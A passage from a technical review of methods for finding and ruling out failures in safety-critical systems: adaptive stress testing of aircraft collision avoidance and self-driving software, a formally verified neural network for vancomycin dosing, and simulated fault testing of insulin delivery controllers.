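They also ran 100 searches with three aircraft, each of 1,000 flights, and found 25 near-collisions. The aircraft began on a circle and headed for its centre, a harder situation than most real traffic. The most important finding involved the messages that pairs of aircraft exchange to agree which will climb and which will descend. If one of three aircraft receives conflicting messages, it normally stays level while the others go around it. In some simulated encounters, all three received conflicting messages and identical advice, so they drew closer without gaining vertical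 separation. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it. AST found a real weakness without using information about the software's design, but this case does not show that it can find weaknesses the developers have missed.

The search was designed to pick manoeuvres that lead to near-collisions, so the 18 and 25 percent are better read as evidence of its efficiency than as collision rates. When Lee and colleagues gave plain random simulation the same computing time on 100 two-aircraft encounters, it found no near-collisions.

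*Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) later applied AST to software that predicts an aircraft's route, with a similar result. AST found more failures, and more likely ones, than random simulation or the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly shifts its sampling towards the runs that came closest to failing.

### Comparing a new system with an old one

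A new system can be safer overall and still fail where the old one succeeded. Differential AST looks for such cases by running two simulators side by side with the same seeds. The reward rises when the system under test fails, falls when the baseline fails, and is higher for likelier disturbances.

Lee and colleagues searched from 2,700 starting situations, with 3,000 iterations each, and kept the ten best paths from each search. They found 28 paths, from 10 starting situations, on which ACAS X had a near-collision and TCAS did not. With the roles reversed, they found 39 paths, from 22 starting situations, on which only TCAS had one. This agrees with the random simulations in which ACAS X was safer, but the counts don't measure how much safer it is.

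In one case, two aircraft were approaching each other vertically, each at more than 70 feet per second. ACAS X advised both to level off, but they crossed in altitude before the pilots could comply. It then strengthened the same advice, which brought them back together. In the same encounter, TCAS gave no advice and the aircraft passed safely. ACAS X tends to alert later than TCAS, which avoids unnecessary alarms but can be a disadvantage when aircraft are climbing or descending fast.

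In a case where only TCAS failed, the aircraft approached each other almost head-on at the same altitude. TCAS gave advice and then reversed it, and because the pilots responded late each time, the aircraft crossed in altitude three times. ACAS X gave its advice slightly earlier and did not reverse it.

### Better search algorithms

Seeds are convenient, but two neighbouring seeds can produce completely different disturbances, so tree search cannot make a failure slightly more likely by reducing a push from 1.5 to 1.4. In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019) instead used deep reinforcement learning, training a neural network to choose the disturbances directly. They tested it on a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing. The search controlled the pedestrians' movements and the errors in the car's sensors, and the car used a deliberately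 unsafe rule that ignored anyone not yet in the road.

Deep reinforcement learning found higher-scoring collisions than tree search in all three scenarios. Koren and colleagues also report that it needed less than 1 percent as many simulator steps, but by their own figures it needed 43 percent as many in the second scenario. They calculated the tree-search figures by multiplying the average for one run by 100. A single tree search took about 4.9 million, 18,500 and 16 million steps to reach its first collision in the three scenarios, while deep reinforcement learning took 0.8 million, 0.8 million and 1 million to settle on a solution. Per run, deep reinforcement learning was therefore several times faster in the first and third scenarios and much slower in the second, which was the easiest.

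The scores also have a problem. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) recommends a reward proportional to the log-probability of each disturbance, but the experiment with the three scenarios used a substitute based on the Mahalanobis distance M, which for a single number is how many standard deviations it lies from the average. The experiment subtracted log(1 + M) from the reward at each step, and some later experiments subtracted M itself.

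The normal distribution squares the distance M, but neither formula does, so a higher score in these experiments does not always mean a likelier collision. In the four-push example, a penalty of M gives the single push of 4 a score of −4 and the four pushes of 1.5 a score of −6, so the single push scores higher even though it is less likely. A penalty of log(1 + M) gives −1.6 and −3.7, which ranks them the same way.

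The first network had to read the simulator's internal state and needed separate training for each starting situation. Koren and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, removed both requirements with a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of its earlier actions. They split each of five starting variables, such as the car's speed, into two ranges, which gave 32 combinations. Tree search found a collision in 21 of them, the earlier network in 29, and the recurrent network in all 32 when it could try many starting points within each combination. At the same 32 points as the other methods, it found only 25 collisions, though these scored better on average.

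All of these searches used the distance between car and pedestrian as a hint of how close they were to a failure. Some systems have no obvious measure of this kind, and without one the step-by-step reward can steer the search away from failures. In the four-push example, the learner would earn the most reward by choosing pushes of zero until it happened to find a failure.

Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, borrowed a solution from video games. Go-Explore saves the points it has reached, picks one that looks promising or that it has rarely tried, replays the actions that led there, and explores at random from that point. Koren and Kochenderfer compared it with the other methods on three versions of the crossing, with 100 iterations each:

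| Version | Distance hint | Tree search | Deep reinforcement learning | Go-Explore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, 50 steps | Yes | Collision | Collision, best score | Collision |
| Medium, 50 steps | No | Collision, best score | None | Collision |
| Hard, 100 steps | No | None | None | Collision |

They then applied the backward algorithm to each collision. It trains a network to reach a failure from a few moments before a known one, then moves the starting point back in steps until the network can cause a failure from the beginning. The network may depart from the original path, so it can find a likelier one. The algorithm improved every collision in the experiment, but it also used batches ten times as large, so extra simulation may explain some of the gain.

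The backward algorithm can also reduce the number of steps a search needs in a detailed simulator. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, searched a simpler simulator first and then used the algorithm to adapt the failures they found to the detailed one. In four case studies, this took between 5 and 44 percent as many steps in the detailed simulator as searching it directly. Those figures exclude the steps in the simpler simulator. In one study, the steps in both simulators came to more than two and a half times as many as the direct search took, so the method may save no time unless the simpler simulator is much faster. It can also miss a failure that has no counterpart in the simpler simulator.

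In a trial on DriveSim, a detailed commercial simulator from NVIDIA, the method found a collision after 4,060 steps, which took 10 hours. The car still used the simple, unsafe driving rule.

Mykel Kochenderfer of Stanford University co-authored all of these solver studies, and they all test nearly the same crossing. There is less evidence from other settings, though other researchers use the method. For example, *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applies AST to ships.

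### How a search can mislead

AST aims for the most likely failure but may not find it. In the four-push example, suppose the search first finds the single push of 4. Making that push slightly smaller removes the failure, and making it larger lowers the score. Small changes therefore never lead to the four pushes of 1.5, even though that path is 33 times as likely. Tree search is guaranteed to find the best path only if it runs forever, so it may still miss that path after 2,000 flights.

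The easy crossing shows that the problem occurs in practice. Koren and Kochenderfer designed it so that average behaviour caused a collision, making the best possible score zero. None of the three methods came close to zero on its own. Tree search and deep reinforcement learning came close only after the backward algorithm improved their results. Refining a failure in this way, or restarting the search from different points, makes a poor answer less likely but does not rule it out.

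A search can also return many versions of the same failure. Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer (2023), in *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference*, note that methods of this kind tend to converge on one type of failure instead of exploring the full range. Engineers who fix that type may not know that others exist. They can search again after each fix, but every new search takes more computation.

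How useful the results are also depends on how failure is defined. In two of the three scenarios that Koren, Alsaif and colleagues tested, the pedestrian walked into the car's path and was to blame for the collision, so the results did not show how to improve the car. The third showed that the car ignored people on the kerb. Counting only collisions caused by the car would have excluded the two unhelpful results, but it would require a formal rule for assigning blame.

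Errors in the disturbance model are harder to notice, because the search takes its probabilities from that model. Under the standard normal distribution, a push of 4 or more occurs about once in 32,000 steps. If a faulty sensor caused one every 1,000 steps, single pushes would cause about three times as many failures as steady ones, but the search would still rank the steady path as the most likely.

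Another strong assumption is that each push is independent of the last. Under this assumption, the pushes add up to 6 or more in about 0.13 percent of flights. If a gust kept the same strength for all four steps, the figure would be 6.7 percent, about 50 times as high.

Lee and colleagues had a similar problem with modelling pilots. Their simulator left out the warnings about nearby traffic that real collision-avoidance systems give before any instructions. These warnings make a pilot less likely to turn suddenly towards another aircraft, so the model made such turns look more likely than they are. The simulator also left out sensor noise and pilots who ignore the advice, so the experiments could not find failures that depend on either. Better data and more realistic models help, and engineers can repeat the search under several plausible models to see whether the same failures are still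 the most likely.

### From likely failures to a failure rate

The probability density of a failure path is useful only for ranking similar paths under the same model. It depends on the units of measurement, and each further time step multiplies it by another factor. Lee and colleagues report a density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ for one near-collision, but this figure is not the probability that the near-collision will happen. Even finding the true most likely path would not give the failure rate.

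The ranking doesn't translate directly into failure rates either. In the four-push example, the most likely steady path to failure is 33 times as likely as the most likely path with a single large push. But steady pushes cause only about 11 times as many failures, because each rate depends on all the paths of that kind.

Plain random simulation can estimate the rate, but it needs many runs when failures are rare. Importance sampling needs fewer because it makes failures happen more often and then corrects for the change. In the example, one could draw pushes that average 1.5 instead of zero, so that the pushes add up to 6 or more in about half of all runs. Each failing run is then weighted by its probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under the new one. A run whose pushes add up to exactly 6 counts as e^−4.5, or about 0.011, of a failure.

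The weighted average gives the true rate of this kind of failure, about 1 in 740. Estimating this rate with a standard error of 10 percent takes about 340 runs, compared with about 74,000 under plain random simulation.

AST helps here because it shows where to centre the sampling. *An Introduction to Rare Event Simulation and Importance Sampling* explains that knowing the most likely failures approximately may be enough, because random sampling also covers the paths around them.

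Overlooking a whole kind of failure is more serious. Most batches of 340 runs centred on 1.5 would contain no failure caused by one large push alone. Such failures make up only about 7 percent of the total in the example, but in a real system the missing kind could be the most common. Delecki and colleagues raise the same concern about the cross-entropy method, which can fail when there are several separate kinds of failure or many variables.

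Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, tested the combination at NASA on a simple runway example. They trained a learner to cause failures and then used it to guide importance sampling. Ten million guided runs gave an estimated failure probability of 3.3 × 10⁻¹³, with a standard error of 1.4 × 10⁻¹³. The exact probability, which is known for this example but for few real systems, was 4.0 × 10⁻¹³. The estimate is imprecise, but random simulation would produce, on average, only one failure in about 2.5 trillion runs.

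Other methods do not rely on a single likeliest path. Sequential Monte Carlo breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, a one-in-a-million event might be split into six stages, each passed by one in ten of the runs that reach it. The program copies the runs that pass each stage and continues from there, so no single run has to pass all six by chance. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) uses this approach to study network failures.

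Delecki and colleagues instead try to sample from the full distribution of failures, so that each kind appears in proportion to its likelihood. In their experiments, their method covered more of the possible failures than methods that treat the system as a black box, but it requires a model of how the system behaves.

*How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) combines sampling with proof. It divides a program's inputs into regions, uses a solver to settle some exactly, and samples those the solver cannot handle. The remaining uncertainty comes from the sampled regions and from any that neither method has resolved. The method gives a failure rate with a stated margin of error, provided the input distribution is right. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) notes that tests of autonomous systems rarely have the explicit probability model that classical importance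 sampling needs. It uses a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, to learn the distribution from data.

Many of these methods are now mature enough for a textbook. *Algorithms for Validation* (Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, 2026), published in November, covers ways to test systems in fields that include aviation, finance and healthcare.

Until recently, nearly all demonstrations of such searches used simple research software. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested two search methods on a commercial self-driving truck system in simulation. AST searched for the most likely sensor errors that would cause a collision, and a diffusion model generated a varied set of failures. Both methods found collisions while the truck was merging or another vehicle was cutting in, but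 plain random simulation found none.

Warner and colleagues then grouped the failures by their pattern of sensor error. When they fed a typical pattern from a group back into the simulator, it caused collisions again in the original scenario and in similar ones. Engineers can therefore look for a shared flaw in how the truck perceives its surroundings, instead of studying each crash separately.

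## Antibiotic dosing: a proof that covers the whole treatment

Hospitals use the antibiotic vancomycin to treat severe infections. Too little may not stop the infection, and too much can damage the kidneys. In *Vancomycert*, Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to choose a dose every 12 hours. They proved that, in their model of the body, the drug's concentration in the blood never exceeds a toxic limit, however many doses the network gives.

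This proof covers a closed loop, unlike the ACAS Xu proofs. Each dose changes the drug concentration, which the network then uses to set the next dose. The network has five inputs (the concentration and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight), hidden layers of 128 and 64 ReLUs, and one output, the dose. It has about 9,000 parameters, fewer than a single ACAS Xu network. The proof is difficult mainly because the treatment has no fixed end.

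### The peak from one dose

Sirman and colleagues use a one-compartment model, which treats the body as a single well-mixed volume V. A swallowed dose D enters the blood at a rate set by the absorption constant kₐ, and the body removes it at a rate set by the elimination constant kₑ. After t hours, the dose contributes a concentration of

C(D, t) = D · kₐ / (V(kₐ − kₑ)) · (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt))

The concentration rises while absorption outpaces elimination, then falls. The peak comes when the two balance, at

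t* = ln(kₐ/kₑ) / (kₐ − kₑ)

Suppose kₐ is 1 per hour, kₑ is 0.1 per hour and V is 50 litres, values chosen for easy arithmetic. The peak then comes after 2.303/0.9 hours, or about 2.6. At that point the two exponentials are 0.7743 and 0.0774, so each milligram adds (0.7743 − 0.0774)/45, or about 0.0155 mg/L.

The peak comes at the same time whatever the dose, and its height is proportional to the dose. If the limit is 20 mg/L and the blood already contains 12 mg/L, the dose can add at most 8 mg/L. The largest safe dose is therefore 8/0.0155, or about 517 mg if the divisor is left unrounded.

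The property for the network follows directly. For every current concentration c from zero up to the limit,

c + (peak per milligram) × (dose chosen by the network) ≤ limit

This is linear in the concentration and the dose, so an ordinary verifier can check it. It is also cautious, because it adds the new peak to the old concentration as if none of the old drug were leaving the blood. In the example, the 12 mg/L already present would fall while the new dose took effect, so the true maximum would be about 17.7 mg/L.

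### Why the property covers any number of doses

The property leads to an invariant, a condition that remains true after every step if it was true before. Here the invariant is that the concentration is within the limit. The proof is by induction:

- Before the first dose, the concentration is within the limit. The property keeps it there until the second dose.
- When the second dose is due, the first is past its peak, so its contribution can only fall. The total is within the limit, and the property applies again.
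- The same reasoning carries each dose to the next, without end.

One can test the argument on the most aggressive controller that the property allows, which always gives the largest permitted dose. With the same constants and limit, it would behave like this:

| Dose | Concentration before (mg/L) | Dose given (mg) | Highest concentration before the next dose (mg/L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1,292 | 20.0 |
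| 2 | 8.6 | 733 | 18.2 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 806 | 18.4 |
| 4 | 7.7 | 797 | 18.4 |

The induction works only if doses are at least t* apart. If the controller gave its second dose after one hour instead of 12, the concentration would be 15.4 mg/L, so the property would allow another 296 mg. But the concentration from the first dose would still be rising toward 20 mg/L, and the total would exceed 24 mg/L. Sirman and colleagues therefore make the minimum interval a condition of the theorem. The 12-hour interval in the example easily meets it.

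Their theorem has a gap at the start of treatment. It allows for a patient who already has some vancomycin in the blood, and the network takes this into account for its first dose. But the theorem's running total includes only the doses the network gives, so the earlier drug is left out after that. As written, the theorem fully describes only patients who start with none. Adding a term for the earlier drug looks like a simple fix. If that drug is already past its peak, the term only falls and the induction still works.

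In Sirman and colleagues' model, elimination is proportional to the concentration, so the curves for separate doses add up exactly. They also call this sum an over-estimate because the body removes a drug faster when there is more of it, but the model already includes that effect. The only safety margin comes from treating the old concentration as constant.

### Dividing the proof between two programs

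No single program handles both halves of this proof well. A verifier can check one decision by a network but cannot cover an endless series of doses. A proof assistant checks each step of a mathematical proof that a person has written in a formal language. It can cover an endless series of doses, but using it to follow the network's 192 hidden units through every case would be impractical.

Sirman and colleagues used the verifier Marabou to prove the network property and the proof assistant Rocq for the induction. They wrote the property once, in a language called Vehicle, which translates it for both programs. If they had written it by hand for each program, the two versions could differ slightly, and the induction would then rely on a property that Marabou had not proved.

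A companion paper describes the Rocq proof, which is about 1,200 lines long. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) reports that Marabou proved the property for a network of the same design, with kₐ set to 3.5 and kₑ to 4.5. The Rocq proof holds for any unequal positive values of the two constants, but Marabou's part of the proof holds only for the values used in that run, so a patient with different constants needs a new Marabou run.

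Vehicle cannot express the exponentials in the peak formula exactly because they are usually irrational. The user instead supplies a number just above and just below each one, and Rocq proves that the true value lies between them. In the example, replacing 0.7743 with 0.775 and 0.0774 with 0.077 lowers the largest allowed dose from 516.6 to 515.8 mg, which is slightly more cautious. The safe direction for rounding depends on which constant is larger. The explanation in *Vancomycert* reverses the two cases, but the specification has them right.

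Marabou's lack of support for strict inequalities also caused trouble. To prove that a total is at most 20, a verifier searches for a case in which it is greater than 20, but Marabou can only check "greater than or equal to". Sirman and colleagues therefore had to prove that the total is strictly less than the limit. No controller can satisfy this when the concentration is already at the limit, because even a dose of zero leaves the total at the limit.

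They solved this by splitting the property in two. Up to 99 percent of the limit, the total must stay strictly below the limit. From 99 percent upwards, the dose must be smaller than ε, a tiny amount that counts as zero. They also tightened the requirement that doses are never negative, so the network must always output a positive number. They added a small offset to its output to ensure this.

Sirman and colleagues reply that the modified properties are still sufficient, and that the Rocq files include the proof. Their argument depends on treating any dose below ε as zero. The network outputs a small dose of vancomycin even at the limit, and a device that delivered it would slightly exceed the limit. The medical effect would be negligible, since 0.1 mg adds less than 0.002 mg/L in the example. But the theorem covers the network only with this rounding rule, so the device's software has to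 apply the rule too.

The proof is weakest where Rocq relies on Marabou. Rocq accepts Marabou's answer as an axiom, a statement taken as true without proof. A bug in Marabou or in Vehicle's translation could therefore lead to a valid Rocq proof that an unsafe network is safe. Troxell and colleagues tested Marabou only on true properties, so their results do not show how likely this is.

Both papers acknowledge the problem and propose checkable proofs as the remedy. Part of this remedy exists for Marabou. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues wrote a checker for Marabou's proofs and used Imandra, another proof assistant, to prove the checker sound (*A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*). The checker took, on average, about 4.6 to 4.8 times as long as the original verification and checking. Daggitt and colleagues expect that Vehicle could use such checkers, but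 they have not yet connected it to any.

### Other ways to cover a closed loop

Splitting the proof between two tools also works outside medicine. *Vehicle* (2022) used this approach to prove that a simulated car stays on the road in a crosswind, provided that the wind changes gradually and the sensor error stays within a stated bound. The verifier checked one steering decision, and an induction in the proof assistant Agda extended the result to journeys of any length.

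In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) started from rules for aircraft that control engineers had already proved safe for all time. They derived a property from those rules, and any network with that property inherits the guarantee. Sirman and colleagues regard this as the closest earlier work to their own. The main differences are that Sirman and colleagues built their safety argument from scratch and used Vehicle to link the two halves of their proof. According to Daggitt and colleagues, Teuber and colleagues linked theirs by hand.

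Reachability analysis is a more automatic approach. The program starts with a set of possible states, calculates a set certain to contain every state the system could reach one step later, and repeats. Each set is usually a little too large, and because the next step starts from that set, the excess can build up.

In the dosing example, the excess comes from treating the concentration and the dose as separate ranges. Suppose the concentration before a dose is between 0 and 8 mg/L, and the aggressive controller chooses the dose. At its peak, the dose adds 20 mg/L if the starting concentration is 0 and 12 mg/L if it is 8. A program that keeps only the two ranges has to allow for a starting concentration of 8 and an increase of 20 together, which gives 28 mg/L, although no patient would go above 20.

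Real tools preserve much more of the connection between such quantities. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) reports results for four of them on 12 closed-loop problems, including a version of ACAS X that gives vertical advice. The time spans are short. In the cruise-control problem, for example, the network makes 50 decisions over five seconds. Daggitt and colleagues put the practical limit at a few hundred steps.

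That ceiling matters less for antibiotics than for a car, because 24 days of treatment takes only 48 doses. A reachability tool might therefore be able to verify a whole course, but *Vancomycert* does not test this. The inductive proof still has advantages, because it does not weaken as the treatment goes on and its Rocq half applies to any patient whose constants meet the conditions.

Another option is a barrier certificate, a function that assigns a number to each state of the system. The number is negative in every starting state and positive in every unsafe one, and it can never go from negative to positive as the system runs. In the dosing proof, "concentration minus limit" plays a similar role, and a person could find it by looking at the equations. For complicated systems, researchers often train a second neural network to serve as the certificate.

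Daggitt and colleagues object that such a certificate is itself an unverified network. Training alone does leave it unverified, but a verifier can check it afterwards, as α,β-CROWN did with the small safety certificates in the 2026 competition. A learned certificate is still harder for a person to understand than the rule that the concentration must stay below 20.

### Where the model differs from the patient

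The proof is about the equations, so it protects a patient only to the extent that the equations and their constants, such as the volume V, fit that patient. Pfizer's *Prescribing Information* for vancomycin gives a volume of 0.3 to 0.43 litres per kilogram of body weight, or 21 to 30 litres for a 70 kg patient. If the true volume is 25 litres and the proof used 50, the supposedly safe dose of 517 mg would raise the concentration from 12 to about 25.5 mg/L.

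Sirman and colleagues adjusted the volume for age and weight when they simulated patients for training. They could not do this in the property, because dividing by a volume that depends on the inputs would make the property non-linear. Each Marabou run therefore uses one volume for all weights from 50 to 100 kg. Running the check with each patient's own volume avoids the mismatch, if that volume is known.

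The constants in the proof can also become wrong during treatment, since vancomycin itself can damage the kidneys. Pfizer reports that the body eliminates half of the drug in four to six hours if the kidneys work normally, but in 7.5 days on average if the patient has no kidney function. With such slow elimination, the dose of 517 mg would raise the concentration in the example to about 21.9 mg/L. The network would receive the higher concentration as input before the next dose, but the property that Marabou proved would no longer guarantee that this dose is safe.

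The theorem also assumes that the network receives the exact concentration. If a blood test shows 12 mg/L when the true concentration is 16 mg/L, a dose of 517 mg raises the true concentration to about 21 mg/L. The crosswind theorem allows for sensor error, and a dosing theorem could do the same by requiring a margin below the limit.

The proof covers temperatures from 36.5 to 40 °C and white blood cell counts from 7,500 to 20,000 per microlitre. This excludes some ordinary patients, such as a recovering patient with a normal count of 6,000 or someone with a fever of 40.5 °C. Sirman and colleagues point out that changes within these ranges do no harm, because the property holds for every combination of values. For a patient outside the ranges, the device would need to stop and call a clinician.

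The model's most basic mismatch with reality is its assumption that patients swallow vancomycin and the whole dose reaches the blood. Hardly any of an oral dose does. The FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* for vancomycin capsules, the official US label, describes volunteers who took 250 mg every eight hours for seven doses. Their blood contained no detectable vancomycin, and their urine contained no more than 0.76 percent of the drug. *Faecal pharmacokinetics of orally administered vancomycin* reports blood concentrations of at most 0.77 mg/L in 11 patients.

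If 1 percent of a dose reached the blood, 517 mg would add about 0.08 mg/L instead of 8. Such a patient would be in little danger of passing the limit, but the drug would not treat an infection outside the gut either. The label restricts the capsules to certain gut infections. Some patients absorb more of the drug, particularly those with severe gut inflammation or kidney failure. *Oral vancomycin induced flushing syndrome in a multiple myeloma patient* cites a review in which concentrations after oral or tube-fed vancomycin ranged from 0 to 49.8 mg/L. A single absorption constant cannot represent this range.

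For infections elsewhere in the body, hospitals give vancomycin through a vein. Pfizer reports an average concentration of about 63 mg/L at the end of a one-hour infusion of 1 gram, falling to 23 mg/L after two hours and 8 mg/L after 11 hours. An ordinary dose would therefore exceed a limit of 20 mg/L for more than two hours. One compartment is too few to describe this decline, because the rate changes. The concentration at first falls fast enough to halve every 1.4 hours, as the drug spreads from the blood into other tissues, but later halves only every 5.9 hours, as the drug leaves the body more slowly.

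Sirman and colleagues acknowledge that more accurate models have several compartments, but say they chose the simpler one to keep the verification manageable. They also argue that the method works for any oral drug because a different drug changes only the constants, but this claim is too broad. The proof needs the effects of separate doses to add up, and they do not for a drug such as phenytoin, an epilepsy medicine whose elimination rate does not rise in proportion to its concentration. However, the induction should also work for an infusion, with a different peak formula, as long as the concentration from each dose has one peak proportional to the dose and then declines.

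### Safe doses and good treatment

A controller that never gives any vancomycin satisfies the intended property, because the concentration never exceeds the limit, but it leaves the patient untreated. The stricter version that Marabou checked requires a positive output, but a network whose output was always positive and less than ε would pass.

Sirman and colleagues trained their network to treat patients, but the paper states that it "has not been evaluated". They simulated 50 patients for 24 days and used a hand-written rule to choose the doses, which gave about 2,400 examples. The network learned to imitate that rule, so at best it doses as well as the rule does on simulated patients. They meant only to show that training can produce a network that satisfies the property. They suggest using real data, or training a network to improve patients' outcomes, and then verifying the result in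 the same way.

A better network would help only if the safety limit left room for effective treatment. Doctors now judge vancomycin doses mainly by total exposure over time instead of by a single concentration. *Observed Trough-Based Vancomycin Dosing Decisions Versus Model-Predicted Bayesian AUC-Guided Recommendations* cites guidelines that recommend a target ratio of 400 to 600 between the area under the concentration curve and the lowest concentration that stops the bacteria from growing. If that concentration is 1 mg/L, the target corresponds to an average of about 17 to 25 mg/L over a day.

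The aggressive controller in the example settles at about 798 mg every 12 hours, which gives a daily exposure of about 320. Even the largest doses the property allows would therefore miss the target. A real device would have a different limit and different constants, but the verifier would still prove the property even if they ruled out effective treatment.

Clinical evidence is needed to determine whether a dosing method helps patients. For example, *Model-informed AUC-guided dosing for parenteral vancomycin in critically ill patients* is a before-and-after study of how a dosing method affected kidney safety and the share of patients who reached the target exposure.

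Formal verification can still rule out some kinds of bad treatment. One could require a dose of at least 300 mg whenever the patient's temperature is above 38 °C and the concentration is below 8 mg/L. A verifier could check this as easily as the safety property, and a controller that never doses would fail the check. These figures are invented, and clinicians would have to choose the real ones.

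## Insulin delivery and hospital alarms: searching for failures with simulated patients

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to take it. An automated insulin delivery system, or artificial pancreas, handles part of the dosing. A sensor under the skin estimates the glucose level, usually every five minutes. A controller uses the readings to calculate a dose, and a pump delivers it. By early 2023, four commercial systems had approval in the US, Europe or both, according to Bagheri, Lamp and colleagues in *Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems*.

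The aim is to keep glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL. Levels below 70 can lead to coma or death, and levels that stay very high can cause a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. Insulin acts slowly. *Model-Based Falsification of an Artificial Pancreas Control System*, by Sankaranarayanan, Kumar and colleagues, puts its peak effect at about 90 minutes after delivery and its duration at four to six hours. Chen (2017) puts the peak at two hours and the duration at up to seven. If the controller delivers too much insulin, it can stop the pump, but it cannot remove the insulin it has already delivered.

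The vancomycin proof worked because each dose had a simple, known effect. Besides insulin, glucose depends on food, exercise and illness, which the controller often cannot measure. No controller can keep glucose in range whatever the patient does, so researchers often search simulations for situations in which the controller performs badly.

### A patient made of equations

A virtual patient is a set of differential equations whose constants describe one person. The open-source simulator Glucosym uses a fairly simple set. Its main equation gives the rate at which glucose G changes:

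dG/dt = P + M − (g + E) · G

P is the rate at which the liver releases glucose, M is the rate at which glucose arrives from meals, g is the rate at which the body removes glucose without insulin, and E is the effect of insulin. Without meals, glucose settles at P/(g + E). With invented values of 1.2 mg/dL per minute for P, 0.002 per minute for g and 0.008 for E, it settles at 120 mg/dL. Doubling the insulin doubles E, and glucose settles at about 67, which is too low. Three more equations describe how insulin moves from the skin to the blood and then takes effect. Each adds a delay, so glucose does not fall immediately.

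The best-known simulator, UVA/Padova, uses a more detailed model. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts the simulator's virtual patients in place of animals for preclinical tests.

### Replaying faults from recalls

Between 2012 and 2021, manufacturers issued 92 recalls of glucose monitors and insulin pumps, covering 7.7 million products. *Design and Validation of an Open-Source Closed-Loop Testbed for Artificial Pancreas Systems* (Zhou, Ren and Kouzel, 2022) reports this count and presents a testbed that recreates similar faults in simulation. The testbed combines two patient simulators, Glucosym and UVA/Padova, with two controllers, OpenAPS and Basal-Bolus. Some patients run OpenAPS on systems they have assembled themselves. Basal-Bolus gives a steady background dose of insulin and larger doses at meals.

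The testbed injects faults by setting a value to zero, freezing it at an earlier reading, or adding or subtracting an error. Each type of fault corresponds to real recalls. For example, one company warned that the cancer drug hydroxyurea could make its glucose sensor read too high.

A falsely high glucose reading can make OpenAPS give too much insulin. The controller predicts where glucose will end up by subtracting the expected effect of insulin already in the body from the current reading. Suppose glucose is 130, the patient has 1.5 units of insulin still to act, and each unit lowers glucose by 40. Glucose is heading for 70. If the sensor reads 190, the controller predicts 130. With a target of 110, it gives more insulin to a patient who is already heading for a low. In one simulation by Zhou and colleagues, a sensor fault of this kind took glucose below 50.

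They ran 882 simulations of 12.5 hours each, combining 14 fault scenarios with nine settings for start time and duration and seven starting glucose levels. Glucose reached a hazardous level in 33.9 percent of the Glucosym runs and 39.3 percent of the UVA/Padova runs. The controllers often failed to keep glucose at safe levels when a fault occurred, but these percentages are not failure rates for patients, because the researchers put a fault in every run. In their other closed-loop tests, the researchers paired each simulator with a different controller, so the gap between the two percentages may have little to do with the simulators.

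Injected faults can also help to build a defence. *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems* (Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues, 2021) uses them to train a monitor that checks each command before it reaches the pump. The monitor learns limits for each patient, such as how fast glucose may be falling before more insulin becomes unsafe. It prevented 54 percent of hazards in simulation. But the design assumes that sensor readings are correct or protected by other means, so the monitor would not catch the false reading in the example above.

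Sensor faults may matter even more for controllers that learn their own rules. In *Security Analysis of RL-Based Artificial Pancreas Systems*, Chang, Krish and Rahmati (2024) tested RL4BG, a controller trained by reinforcement learning. They modelled a worst-case sensor failure and a smaller distortion that lasts longer and is harder to notice. Either could come from a natural fault or an attacker. They concluded that such controllers may be vulnerable, and in an updated version, *On the Security of RL–Based Artificial Pancreas Systems* (2026), that they are vulnerable. They recommend training controllers on deliberately corrupted readings.

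### Looking for broken properties

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues searched for new combinations of ordinary events that cause harm, which replaying known faults cannot reveal. They studied an insulin pump controller meant for overnight use. It predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead, shuts the pump off if the prediction is 80 or lower, and can add insulin if it is 150 or higher. They connected the actual software, about 900 lines of code, to a virtual patient. An earlier version had already been tested in a trial with 45 patients.

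Each simulation had 127 inputs. Seven described the evening, including the times and sizes of two meals and the dose the patient took for them. The other 120 were sensor errors, each anywhere from −20 to 20 mg/dL. The researchers wrote ten questions about the controller as precise properties and looked for inputs that broke them. Eight of the ten broke. Six of the questions were:

| Can this happen? | Result |
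|---|---|
| The pump resumes normal delivery at 70 or below, before reaching its time limit for staying off | Yes |
| The controller adds extra insulin at 80 or below | Not found in 750 simulations; the closest case was at about 90 |
| The pump shuts off at 300 or above | Yes, for five minutes at about 400 |
| Glucose stays above 300 for more than three hours | Yes |
| The controller causes a low when glucose would have stayed above 80 without it | Yes |
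| The controller lets glucose pass 300 when it would have stayed below 180 without it | Not found in about 700 simulations |

The search tool, S-TaLiRo, can measure how close each simulation came to breaking a property and use that distance to choose the next inputs. One of its adaptive methods, simulated annealing, worked less well here than random sampling, so the researchers sampled the inputs at random. Because the samples were random, the rule of three applies. After 750 simulations without a violation, we can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 0.4 percent of inputs drawn this way make the controller add insulin when glucose is at 80 or below.

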